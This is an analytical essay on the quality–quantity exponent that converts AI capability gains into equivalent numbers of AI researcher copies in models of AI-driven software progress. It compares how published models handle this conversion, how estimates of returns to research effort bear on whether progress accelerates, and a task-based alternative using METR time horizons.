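# Estimating the quality–quantity exponent in models of AI research productivity

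## What the exponent measures

A laboratory that uses its own AI systems as researchers has a fixed amount of inference compute, the computation that runs trained models. It can use this to run many copies of a weaker model or fewer copies of a stronger one. The quality–quantity exponent measures how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth. Anyone modelling AI research done by AI needs this exponent, or an assumption in its place, because the equations usually take a single figure for research labour, and AI systems can add to that labour by becoming either more numerous or better.

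Three quantities enter the comparison. Copies (N) are the AI instances at work at the same time. Capability (q) is how good each copy is at research. Effective research labour (E) is the research work that all the copies supply together, in equivalents of one reference researcher or model. The exponent, γ (gamma), connects them:

E = N × q^γ

Multiplying capability by x is worth multiplying the number of copies by x^γ. Doubling capability is worth having 1.41 times as many copies if γ = 0.5, twice as many if γ = 1, and four times as many if γ = 2.

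Suppose the laboratory's compute can run either 1,000 copies of the weaker model or 400 copies of a model twice as capable. The 400 stronger copies do the work of 566 weaker ones if γ is 0.5, 800 if γ is 1, and 1,600 if γ is 2. Running the stronger model gets more work done only when γ exceeds about 1.32, the value at which doubling capability makes up for the 2.5-fold difference in the number of copies.

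We can also calculate γ from an exchange rate. If one copy of the stronger model does the work of eight copies of the weaker one on a specified task, and the stronger model scores four times as high on the capability scale, then 4^γ = 8 and γ = 1.5.

The number of AI researchers is easier to measure than their quality. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI that can fully replace a human AI researcher. They calculate the number of copies by multiplying algorithm quality by inference compute, then dividing by the compute needed to run one copy. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate a similar count. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. On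 a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily token capacity by 500,000 gives a workforce of 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's systems.

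Capability has no natural unit. It can be measured by effective training compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. A third is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A doubling on one of these scales is not a doubling on another, so a value of γ is meaningless without a stated scale.

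Over time, what matters is growth. Writing g for a growth rate, the equation becomes

g_E = g_N + γ g_q

and capability's share of the growth in research labour is γ g_q divided by g_E. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supplies convenient figures. Its estimate has effective training compute growing tenfold a year and inference compute 2.5-fold, and it multiplies the two to get 25-fold growth in AI research effort. That multiplication is γ = 1 without the name, if effective training compute is the capability scale and a copy costs the same to run from year to year. Other values of γ, with the same two growth rates, change the total a great deal:

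| γ | Growth in effective research labour per year | Share from capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.9-fold | 56% |
| 1 | 25-fold | 72% |
| 2 | 250-fold | 83% |

### From research labour to progress

Research labour matters in these models because it improves software, and better software supplies more research labour. Chan and colleagues write the first half of that loop in a form that economists use for innovation generally:

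dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the software level (the accumulated quality of the algorithms), and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is effective research labour, as above.

The parallel-work exponent, λ (lambda), is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when 1% more research labour is applied in parallel. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes it as a "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which twice as many researchers working at once achieve less than twice as much because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. He therefore caps λ at 1.

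This affects γ because E counts copies that work in parallel. An improvement that avoids the losses of parallel work is therefore worth more copies than one might expect. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the research organisation Forethought compares having thirty times as many researchers with having researchers who think thirty times faster. On its median assumptions, which include λ = 0.6, the larger team speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster team by a factor of 5.5. Matching the faster team would take about 290 times as many researchers working in parallel.

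Idea difficulty, β (beta), measures how quickly further software gains become harder as the software level, A, rises. Dividing the equation by A shows that, with constant research labour, each 1% rise in A lowers the percentage growth rate of A by β%. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already made, such as removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data and correcting the balance between model size and data quantity.

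Software can grow at a steady percentage rate only if research labour grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so λ g_E = β g_A. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times the software level doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, another Forethought report, illustrate r with a toy example in which all software gains go into running more copies. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (six, then eighteen), the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. Here r is about 0.63.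 If each further doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and infinitely many fit into 8 months. Here r is about 1.71. The threshold between the two cases is r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as much research as the last.

A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating while compute hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. A temporary burst of acceleration does not count. Tadepalli's precise condition is that, as the software level rises without limit, each further 1% increase must keep raising the growth rate of software by some percentage that does not shrink towards zero. In the equation above, this condition also means that A reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that accelerating growth does not always do so. If dA/dt = A log A, A grows faster than any exponential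 but never reaches infinity in finite time. This growth would also fail Tadepalli's test, although it never stops accelerating. Using these definitions does not require believing that A will actually become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI progress meets computational and physical limits.

### Why the size of the exponent matters

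A laboratory can use better software in two ways. It can raise running efficiency, which is the number of copies of fixed capability that one unit of inference compute can run, or train a more capable model on the same training compute. Chan and colleagues treat each as a separate case. If all the gains go into running efficiency, E rises in proportion to A, because doubling the efficiency doubles the number of researchers the laboratory can run. Progress then accelerates when r is above 1.

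If all the gains go into capability, the number of copies stays the same and each copy improves. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises linearly with these gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable", and so they arrive at the same condition. Their assumption is equivalent to γ = 1 when gains are measured in training efficiency. Without this assumption, E rises as A^γ, and progress accelerates only when γ × r is above 1. Gains that make models smarter feed back into research more weakly than gains that reduce the compute needed to run models if γ is below 1, and more strongly if γ is above 1.

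Estimates of r are close enough to 1 that the value of γ can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Chan and colleagues use estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and two of the three 90% intervals reach below 1. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With γ = 1, each doubling of software then takes about 76% as long as the last, and Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. With γ = 0.5 in the same equation, each doubling takes 24% longer than the last, so progress slows down. With γ = 2, each doubling takes only 29% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster in under six months. The break-even value,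 at which every doubling takes the same time, is γ = 0.72.

The figures in months are less reliable than the direction of the result. A λ of 1.40 is above the ceiling of 1 that Ord and Tadepalli both set, and it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Whether progress accelerates depends only on γ and the ratio r, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λ and β separately. Tadepalli points out that the software level has no natural units, so data can identify ratios like r but not the separate parameters.

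A real software gain can also raise both the quality and the quantity of research labour. Forethought estimates that doubling training efficiency lets a developer train a model with twice the effective compute and run that model on 1.41 times less compute, which is half a doubling of running efficiency. With effective training compute as the capability scale, research labour then doubles γ + 0.5 times in total, so γ = 0.5 is enough for one full doubling, and the fizzle in the previous calculation turns back into acceleration. The result is sensitive to both the half-doubling and γ, but γ is much harder to estimate.

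One way to avoid the problem is to count running efficiency alone. In the standard version, as Ord sets it out, AI labour is compute times computational efficiency, and he remarks that this describes a "labour explosion", not an explosion of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent at every point, and the best path presumably mixes the two. That seems right, because a laboratory that found γ to be small could put its gains into copies instead. But we need estimates of r to know whether even the lower-bound version leads to an explosion, and Chan and colleagues note that those estimates come from data on training efficiency. Such data measure how much compute a developer needs to reach a given capability in training, not how many researchers it can run, so it is hard to avoid converting between capability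 and copies.

### Names and notation

γ has no agreed name. "Quality–quantity exponent" is a descriptive label, and the works discussed here use other terms for the same trade-off. Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, from efficiency, and gives each its own elasticity (μ for capability and η for efficiency). Eth and Davidson use no separate symbol because they define the size of a capability gain as the efficiency gain that would raise AI's cognitive output by the same amount.

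The other letters also vary between papers. Effective research labour is E for Chan and colleagues and L for Ord, while Tadepalli uses R for research output, which includes human work. Forethought writes the software level as S. The letter r is the most likely to mislead. Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 exactly when λ/β does but usually has a different value. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for instance, Ord's r is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5. With the averages from Ho and Whitfill, both are 1.39, but only because β is almost exactly 1. Forethought's r_cog multiplies λ/β by a further exponent, set at 0.5 in its median case, to allow for the compute that experiments need alongside labour.

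## How models convert capability into equivalent copies

The simplest models of AI research done by AI leave capability out, so they need no value for γ. In these models, better software gives the laboratory more AI researchers, all of the same quality. Models that include capability have to convert it into copies. The conversion can be in the equation for research labour or in the definition of software progress, and it is sometimes hard to spot.

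### Counting only copies

Ord writes the copies-only model as L = CA, where L is AI labour, C is compute and A is computational efficiency. If we put L in place of E in the equation for software progress, we get

dA/dt = C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates when λ > β, which is the condition r > 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A takes 87% as long as the one before.

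Ord finds this approach in earlier work by the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Hans Moravec (1999 and 2003), who modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law. His recent example, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), adds links between research sectors, so that progress in one makes research in others more productive. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

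The advantage of L = CA is that it requires no measure of intelligence and no exchange rate. Ord views such a labour explosion as something of a lower bound, but the bound applies only once a copy can do a researcher's whole job. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

Even then, a thousand copies of one model may produce less than a thousand equally capable human researchers, because the copies share the same blind spots, while people differ in their training and ideas. λ allows for some duplication of effort, but its estimates come from human research, so they may understate the losses among identical workers.

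### Treating capability gains as proportional

Chan and colleagues want the software level A to cover both efficiency and capability, but admit that it is unclear how to trade one off against the other. They address this with the linear assumption, which sets γ = 1 for gains in training efficiency.

Ho and Whitfill need the same assumption, which they state in a footnote. In their model, the effective number of simulated researchers is proportional to A. This holds exactly if A measures inference efficiency, but if A measures training efficiency, it holds only if the effective number of researchers is linear in training compute.

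The linear assumption is convenient, but neither work offers evidence for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that an exponent of 1 might be too low, because even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If no finite number could, raising γ above 1 would not fix the problem, and the model would need a separate condition for capability, as Tadepalli's has.

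Ho and Whitfill think the adjustment could raise or lower r. The returns to intelligence in research might be extremely high, which would raise r. But research output measured as intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r. These two adjustments can cancel out. Suppose intelligence doubles each time effective training compute quadruples. Then r is half as large when output is measured as intelligence, but a doubling of intelligence is worth twice as many doublings of copies as a doubling of effective compute, so the product r × γ stays the same.

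Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build this into their model by giving capability its own place in the feedback loop. Algorithms and training compute together determine capability, and capability raises the rate at which algorithms improve. The strength of the loop is the product of two elasticities (an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input). If ε is the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in the software level, their condition for acceleration becomes, with the number of copies fixed,

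(1 − β) + λγε > 1

or, equivalently, r × γ × ε > 1. The linear assumption amounts to setting γε = 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the ECI instead of converting it into copies. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising. This is a good way to assess whether today's mixture of people and AI systems has reached the threshold, but it doesn't show how many copies a capability gain is worth. A laboratory would need to know that to decide how to use its software gains.

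### Hiding the conversion in the definition of software

Forethought's model, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, has no γ in its equations. Cognitive labour is proportional to the software level by definition, because Davidson and Houlden, much like Eth and Davidson, measure an improvement in capability or thinking speed by the number of parallel copies that would have been equally useful.

The conversion comes back when they estimate r, because their data measure training efficiency. They start from an estimate by Epoch AI for computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They then adjust this figure in five steps:

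| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training efficiency also improves capability | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and prompting | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The capability adjustment treats one doubling of training efficiency as worth two doublings of copies, a judgement based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The hardware adjustment allows for the possibility that researchers have been picking easy gains at each new scale of hardware. It reduces r by the ratio of two estimated doubling times for efficiency, Epoch's 9 months and OpenAI's 16 months, the latter measured at a fixed level of capability.

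The final estimate of r is proportional to the number of doublings of copies that a doubling of training efficiency is assumed to be worth. This is because every step in the calculation multiplies r, including the last, which reduces it by about 30%. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth only one doubling of copies, as in the linear assumption, the median r would be 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down from the start. For the median r to stay above 1, a doubling of training efficiency has to be worth more than about 1.7 doublings of copies.

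Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the conversion is speculative, so they also estimate r for running efficiency alone. They cut 1.4 by up to half, to about 1, because running efficiency can grow more slowly than training efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to allow for techniques such as distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and lower numerical precision. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1.

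That check is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together reduced the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. If those adjustments apply equally to running efficiency, r falls to between 0.3 and 0.6. The model's prediction of accelerating progress therefore depends heavily on how many equivalent copies a gain in capability is worth.

### A general function for research labour

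The models so far are special cases of a more general equation:

E = Z(H, A·K_inf, A·K_train)

H is the number of human researchers. A·K_inf is effective inference compute, which determines how many AI systems the laboratory can run. A·K_train is effective training compute, which determines how capable they are. Z can be any function of these three quantities.

Suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers once effective training compute is high enough, and that any further capability makes no difference. Then Z is H + A·K_inf/c, where c is the compute needed to run one copy. Without the humans, this is Ord's L = CA. A constant γ requires a different function, which multiplies the number of copies, A·K_inf/c, by (A·K_train)^γ. This is a strong assumption, because it means that doubling effective training compute is worth the same proportional increase in copies whatever the current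 capability and however many copies are already running.

When people still do part of the work, the number of copies that a capability improvement is worth can depend on how many copies there already are. Suppose AI can do a share θ of research tasks, and research labour is E = H^(1−θ) × N^θ, where H is the number of human researchers and N is the number of AI copies. Greater capability means a higher θ. With 100 copies per human researcher, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies research labour by 1.6, which would otherwise take 2.5 times as many copies. With 10,000 copies per human researcher, the same improvement is worth 6.3 times as many copies. The improvement is worth more when copies are plentiful because the tasks AI cannot do were limiting how much the extra copies added.

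In this example, θ also weakens the feedback from copies to progress. If θ stays fixed while the number of copies grows, progress accelerates only when r × θ is greater than 1. If AI can do half the tasks, for instance, r must be above 2. A constant γ is therefore easier to defend for AI systems that already do the whole job than for earlier systems that do only part of it.

### Dividing software progress between capability and copies

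With a constant γ, we can work out what happens when a laboratory spends only part of its software progress on capability. Let s be the share that goes into capability, counted in doublings, and measure capability as effective training compute. The remaining share, 1 − s, goes into running efficiency. Starting from a software level of 1, and with hardware fixed, capability rises to A^s and the number of copies is multiplied by A^(1−s). This assumes that a copy of the more capable model uses no more compute. Research labour is then

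E = A^(1−s) × (A^s)^γ = A^((1−s)+γs)

Putting this into the equation for software progress makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ((1−s)+γs)−β). Progress accelerates when

r × ((1 − s) + γs) > 1

For example, take r = 1.2 and s = 0.5. If γ = 0.5, the left-hand side is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90, and progress slows down. If γ = 1.5, it is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.50, and progress accelerates.

When γ = 1, the bracket equals 1 for every value of s. A doubling of software gives one doubling of research labour however the laboratory spends it. This is why Chan and colleagues get the same condition from their all-efficiency and all-capability cases. For any other value of γ, we need to know the split. The table shows how large γ has to be for progress to accelerate:

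| r | A quarter of progress goes into capability | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1.9 | any positive value | 0.05 | 0.53 |

If r is above 1, extra copies alone can sustain acceleration, and the laboratory risks spending too much on capability when γ is low. If r is below 1, the laboratory can sustain acceleration only if γ is above 1.

A laboratory free to choose s would have no reason to mix improvements in efficiency and intelligence, because research labour grows fastest with s = 1 if γ is above 1 and with s = 0 if γ is below 1. Ord presumes that the best path involves both. This can be right only if the simple equation omits something, such as gains getting harder to find in the direction the laboratory pursues most, or tasks that need a minimum level of capability.

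The r in this calculation must not already include the value of capability. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 includes it, so multiplying their figure by the bracket would count capability twice.

### When a more capable model costs more to run

So far γ has compared equal numbers of copies. Call this the gross exponent. A laboratory with a fixed amount of inference compute faces another problem, because a more capable model is often larger and more expensive to run. If the cost of running one copy rises as q^κ (κ is the Greek letter kappa), the number of copies falls by the same factor. Research labour from the same inference compute then changes as

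q^γ / q^κ = q^(γ−κ)

The net exponent is γ − κ. When it is negative, the laboratory gets more research done by running the weaker model.

If capability comes from more training compute, κ is near 0.5. This follows from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which found that developers should scale up a language model's size and its training data equally. Training compute is proportional to size multiplied by data, so size grows with the square root of training compute. The compute needed to generate each token is roughly proportional to size, so it also grows roughly with the square root of training compute.

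Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much training compute. The model is ten times larger, so the same inference compute runs a tenth as many copies. If the gross exponent is 1, each copy does 100 times as much work and total research labour rises tenfold. If it is 0.5, each copy does ten times as much work and the total stays the same. If it is 0.3, the total falls by 60%.

Better algorithms can raise capability without increasing the inference compute each copy needs. If a new training method produces a better model of the same size, κ is near 0 and the gross and net exponents are nearly equal. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware is fixed and capability gains come from software, so the gross exponent is usually closer to what we need. But past models improved through both larger training runs and better algorithms, so an exponent estimated from their output per unit of inference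 compute will be between γ − 0.5 and γ, depending on how much of the progress came from size.

### Advances that improve both sides at once

The split into s and 1 − s assumes that a laboratory can direct each software gain towards either capability or running efficiency. Many advances improve both, so the two shares can add up to more than 1.

Davidson and Houlden describe an advance that lets a smaller model match the performance of a larger one. If the new model is half the size, running it takes half as much computation. Training it takes a quarter as much, because it needs half as much data and half as much computation per piece of data. Each doubling of training efficiency therefore comes with half a doubling of running efficiency. They add that other kinds of advance often improve both by similar amounts.

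Suppose the laboratory doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a more capable model on the same hardware. With the older methods, a model this capable would be 1.41 times as large and need 1.41 times as much compute to run.

If the advance makes models smaller, it exactly offsets the extra resources needed to run each copy, so the number of copies stays the same and research labour doubles γ times. If the advance makes all computation twice as efficient, the model is still 1.41 times larger, but each operation needs half the resources. The laboratory can therefore run 1.41 times as many copies, and research labour doubles γ + 0.5 times.

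With γ = 0.5 and an r of 1.2 measured on training efficiency, the test for acceleration gives 0.6 for the smaller models and 1.2 for the cheaper computation, so progress slows in the first case and accelerates in the second. Setting γ = 1 no longer makes the details irrelevant, because the two results are then 1.2 and 1.8.

Forethought takes the value of greater capability and adds half a doubling for cheaper running. It measures that value as output per unit of runtime compute, which makes it a net exponent. With κ = 0.5, adding half a doubling converts it to the gross exponent. The rule that research labour doubles γ + 0.5 times is therefore correct for smaller models only if γ is the net exponent. A gross exponent of 0.5 gives half a doubling of research labour, and acceleration at r = 1.2 would need a gross exponent of at least 0.83. Forethought assumes that a doubling of training efficiency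 is worth two doublings of copies, which corresponds to a net exponent of 1.5 and a gross exponent of 2.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

How large γ needs to be depends on r, and published estimates of r vary widely. Davidson and Houlden list Epoch's earlier estimates for computer vision and several older kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill estimate r for three fields of AI, and also give growth rates for OpenAI from which we can calculate r. Tadepalli estimates r from the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks.

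| Field or data | What improves | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Running efficiency | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming | Running efficiency | 1.1 | – |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic problems) | Running efficiency | 1.6 | – |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | Training efficiency | 1.4 | – |
| Computer vision and reinforcement learning, newer estimates | Training efficiency | 1.2 or more | 0.73–2.09 and 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
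| Language models | Training efficiency | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Training efficiency | 0.96 | – |
| Fixed set of tasks | Efficiency on those tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Ho and Whitfill measure research input in the three fields of AI by the number of published papers. They compare its growth with existing estimates of how quickly training efficiency has improved. Because they have only one average rate of improvement for each field, they use Bayesian inference with fairly uninformative priors. Computer chess has better data because the ratings of chess programs form a time series. It also has the lowest estimate in the table.

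The OpenAI figures are not based on paper counts. Ho and Whitfill put annual growth, in natural logarithms, at 1.3 for compute spending, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for training efficiency. They estimate that a 1% increase in compute raises research input by 0.67%. If a 1% increase in staff raises it by the remaining 0.33%, research input grows by about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or 0.96. This calculation assumes that training efficiency has improved at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for that weak, and suggest that improvement may have accelerated with reasoning models.

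They also doubt both measures of research input. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff and compute misses academic research. Since academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, including them would raise r. However, Chan and colleagues point out that some software advances, including the transformer architecture used in today's language models, bring large gains only at high levels of training compute. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have depended on growing hardware, in which case r would be lower with hardware fixed.

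Compute for experiments could matter more than any of this. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates of r should be divided by three if research input depends on labour and compute in the proportions above and compute stops growing. This lowers even the estimate for language models to 0.63. Acceleration would then need a γ above 1.6 if all software progress went into capability, and above 2.2 if half did.

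Davidson and Houlden deduct much less for the same problem, reducing r from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the available compute, so laboratories have made progress without being able to run more of these experiments over time. This is a reasonable argument against the full factor of three, but it does not show that a quarter is the right deduction. If large experiments are essential, a rapidly growing AI workforce could still have to wait for them.

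The equation itself may also fail at these speeds, because economists developed it for economies in which research inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill object that it puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a sudden, huge increase in researchers would produce almost unlimited progress at once. In reality, researchers must wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

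The estimates for AI measure training efficiency, so using them also means accepting some value of γ or assuming that training and running efficiency respond to research in the same way. The estimates for older software measure running efficiency directly, but chess programs and logic solvers are a poor guide to language models.

The break-even γ is uncertain because the intervals for r are wide. If all software progress goes into capability and the number of copies stays fixed, the 90% interval for language models implies a break-even γ between 0.31 and 0.93. The widest interval for r in the table, 0.38 to 2.71, implies a break-even γ between 0.37 and 2.6.

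## Models in which copies cannot replace capability

With a constant γ, some number of weak researchers can always match a strong one. If the strong researcher is 100 times as capable, it takes 10,000 weak ones when γ = 2 and a million when γ = 3. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. In his example, the standard model implies that a large enough class of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

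The problem remains even when the model allows for the losses of parallel work. With λ = 0.6, each doubling of the class still speeds up progress by 52%, however large the class is, so a large enough class overtakes any one researcher.

Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all. Extra copies of a model then help only with the tasks the model can already do.

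### Dividing research into tasks

The model has infinitely many small research tasks, which form a continuum from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). AI can do every task up to the number α (alpha) and none beyond it, so α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli uses "capability" to mean this share.

Human researchers (H) can work on any task, but AI can work only on the tasks up to α. On those tasks, each unit of inference compute does the work of ν (nu) researchers. Tadepalli calls ν efficiency. Multiplying ν by the laboratory's inference compute gives AI labour (X), measured in human-researcher equivalents. Within a task, human and AI labour add together.

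The tasks then combine into total research labour, E, which here includes human work:

E = [∫ e(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here e(i) is the labour on task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. Tadepalli assumes that σ is between 0 and 1, which makes the tasks complements. For example, if nobody can choose which experiments to run, writing code faster achieves little. At the extreme of σ = 0, the task with the least labour determines the total.

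The laboratory assigns people and compute to get as much research done as possible. While AI labour is plentiful, it puts all its people on the tasks that AI cannot do, and total research labour is

E = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If α rises above X/(H + X), each automated task gets so little AI labour that some people contribute more by returning to automated tasks. E then equals H + X.

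The table applies these formulas with σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value. It gives total research labour as a multiple of what the human researchers would supply alone.

| AI labour per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | about 134,000 |

Suppose a laboratory has 10 units of AI labour per human researcher. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% increases research labour from 4.3 to 11. If the share stays at 50%, research labour cannot exceed 5.9, however many copies the laboratory adds.

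The next improvement, from 90% to 99%, adds almost nothing in the same laboratory. In a laboratory with 100 units of AI labour per human, it is worth as much as multiplying the number of copies by 1.9. With 1,000 units, it again achieves more than any number of copies could. No single γ can describe this, because the same improvement can be worth no extra copies, some, or more than any finite number, depending on how many copies are already running.

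### The two conditions for acceleration

Better software improves both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli assumes that

1 − α = A^(−μ) and ν = c × A^η

where c is a constant. A 1% rise in the software level, A, then raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With compute and the number of human researchers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

r × η > 1 and r × μ/(1−σ) > 1

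Tadepalli calls r × η the efficiency returns, meaning the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The capability returns, r × μ/(1−σ), are the number of times the ceiling on research labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. This ceiling, shown in the bottom row of the table, is the most research labour could reach at a given α with unlimited AI labour.

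If efficiency is the only thing that improves fast enough, the tasks people still have to do limit overall progress. AI labour becomes abundant, but research labour stays close to a ceiling that rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In the 50% column, increasing AI labour from 100 to 1,000 units raises the total by only 6%.

If capability improves fast enough but the supply of AI labour does not grow, the laboratory spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Research labour can never exceed H + X, so a laboratory with 10 units of AI labour per human cannot exceed 11 units of research labour per human, even if AI learns to do every task. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. A fixed population cannot keep finding ideas at the same rate when each idea takes more work to find than the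 last.

In the long run, research labour grows at the rate of AI labour or the rate of the ceiling, whichever is lower. If AI labour doubles once a year and the ceiling doubles three times a year, research labour eventually doubles once a year, and it would still do so if the ceiling doubled six times a year. With a constant γ, the two sources of growth add (g_E = g_N + γ g_q), so faster gains in capability can always make up for slower growth in copies.

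Other models of research also limit what extra copies can do. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, in which an AI agent is like a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. Tadepalli notes that they treat AI labour as abundant, so only the height matters. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones writes that the effect of AI on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity on them and the strength of bottlenecks. These correspond to α, ν and σ.

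### Quality within a task

Tadepalli counts better work on a task that AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, equivalent to doing adequate work more cheaply. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, ν rises and α stays the same.

Quality and quantity can therefore still substitute for each other within each task. Tadepalli acknowledges this but considers it easier to accept than substitution across research as a whole. That is reasonable for routine coding, where several adequate attempts and a test can often replace one excellent attempt. It is much less convincing for choosing a research direction. If AI can choose directions at all, the model again implies that enough mediocre choices equal a brilliant one, which is close to the assumption the Radford example was meant to reject.

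Tadepalli's definitions also explain why capability alone cannot sustain acceleration. In ordinary usage, a model that reasons better is more capable, and it will probably do its existing tasks better as well as learn new ones. He would count the improvement on existing tasks as efficiency. His result does not show that a laboratory would stall if it put all its software gains into smarter models, because smarter models could raise both α and ν.

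### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

Nobody can observe α directly, because there is no complete list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only aggregate shares. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly α is growing.

He measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He weights tasks by the hours they take, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. He assumes that task lengths above four hours follow a Pareto tail, so the share of work in tasks longer than T hours is proportional to T^(−k).

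The share of work that only people can do is then proportional to h^(−k), where h is the time horizon. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, leaving 2^(−1.31), or about 40%.

In METR's data, 74% of the working hours are in tasks longer than four hours. From that figure, the formula predicts that a model with an eight-hour horizon would leave 30% of the work to people, and one with a 16-hour horizon would leave 12%. In the data, 37% of the hours are in tasks longer than eight hours, so automation is somewhat slower than the formula predicts.

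The estimate of k depends on few long tasks. Tadepalli uses 96 tasks that people have completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Starting the tail at one hour instead of four lowers k to 0.52, and each doubling then automates 30% of the remaining work. Real programming issues from a METR study of open-source developers give a k of 1.87, or 73% per doubling. But METR asked those developers to choose issues that would take at most two hours, which excluded much of the long work.

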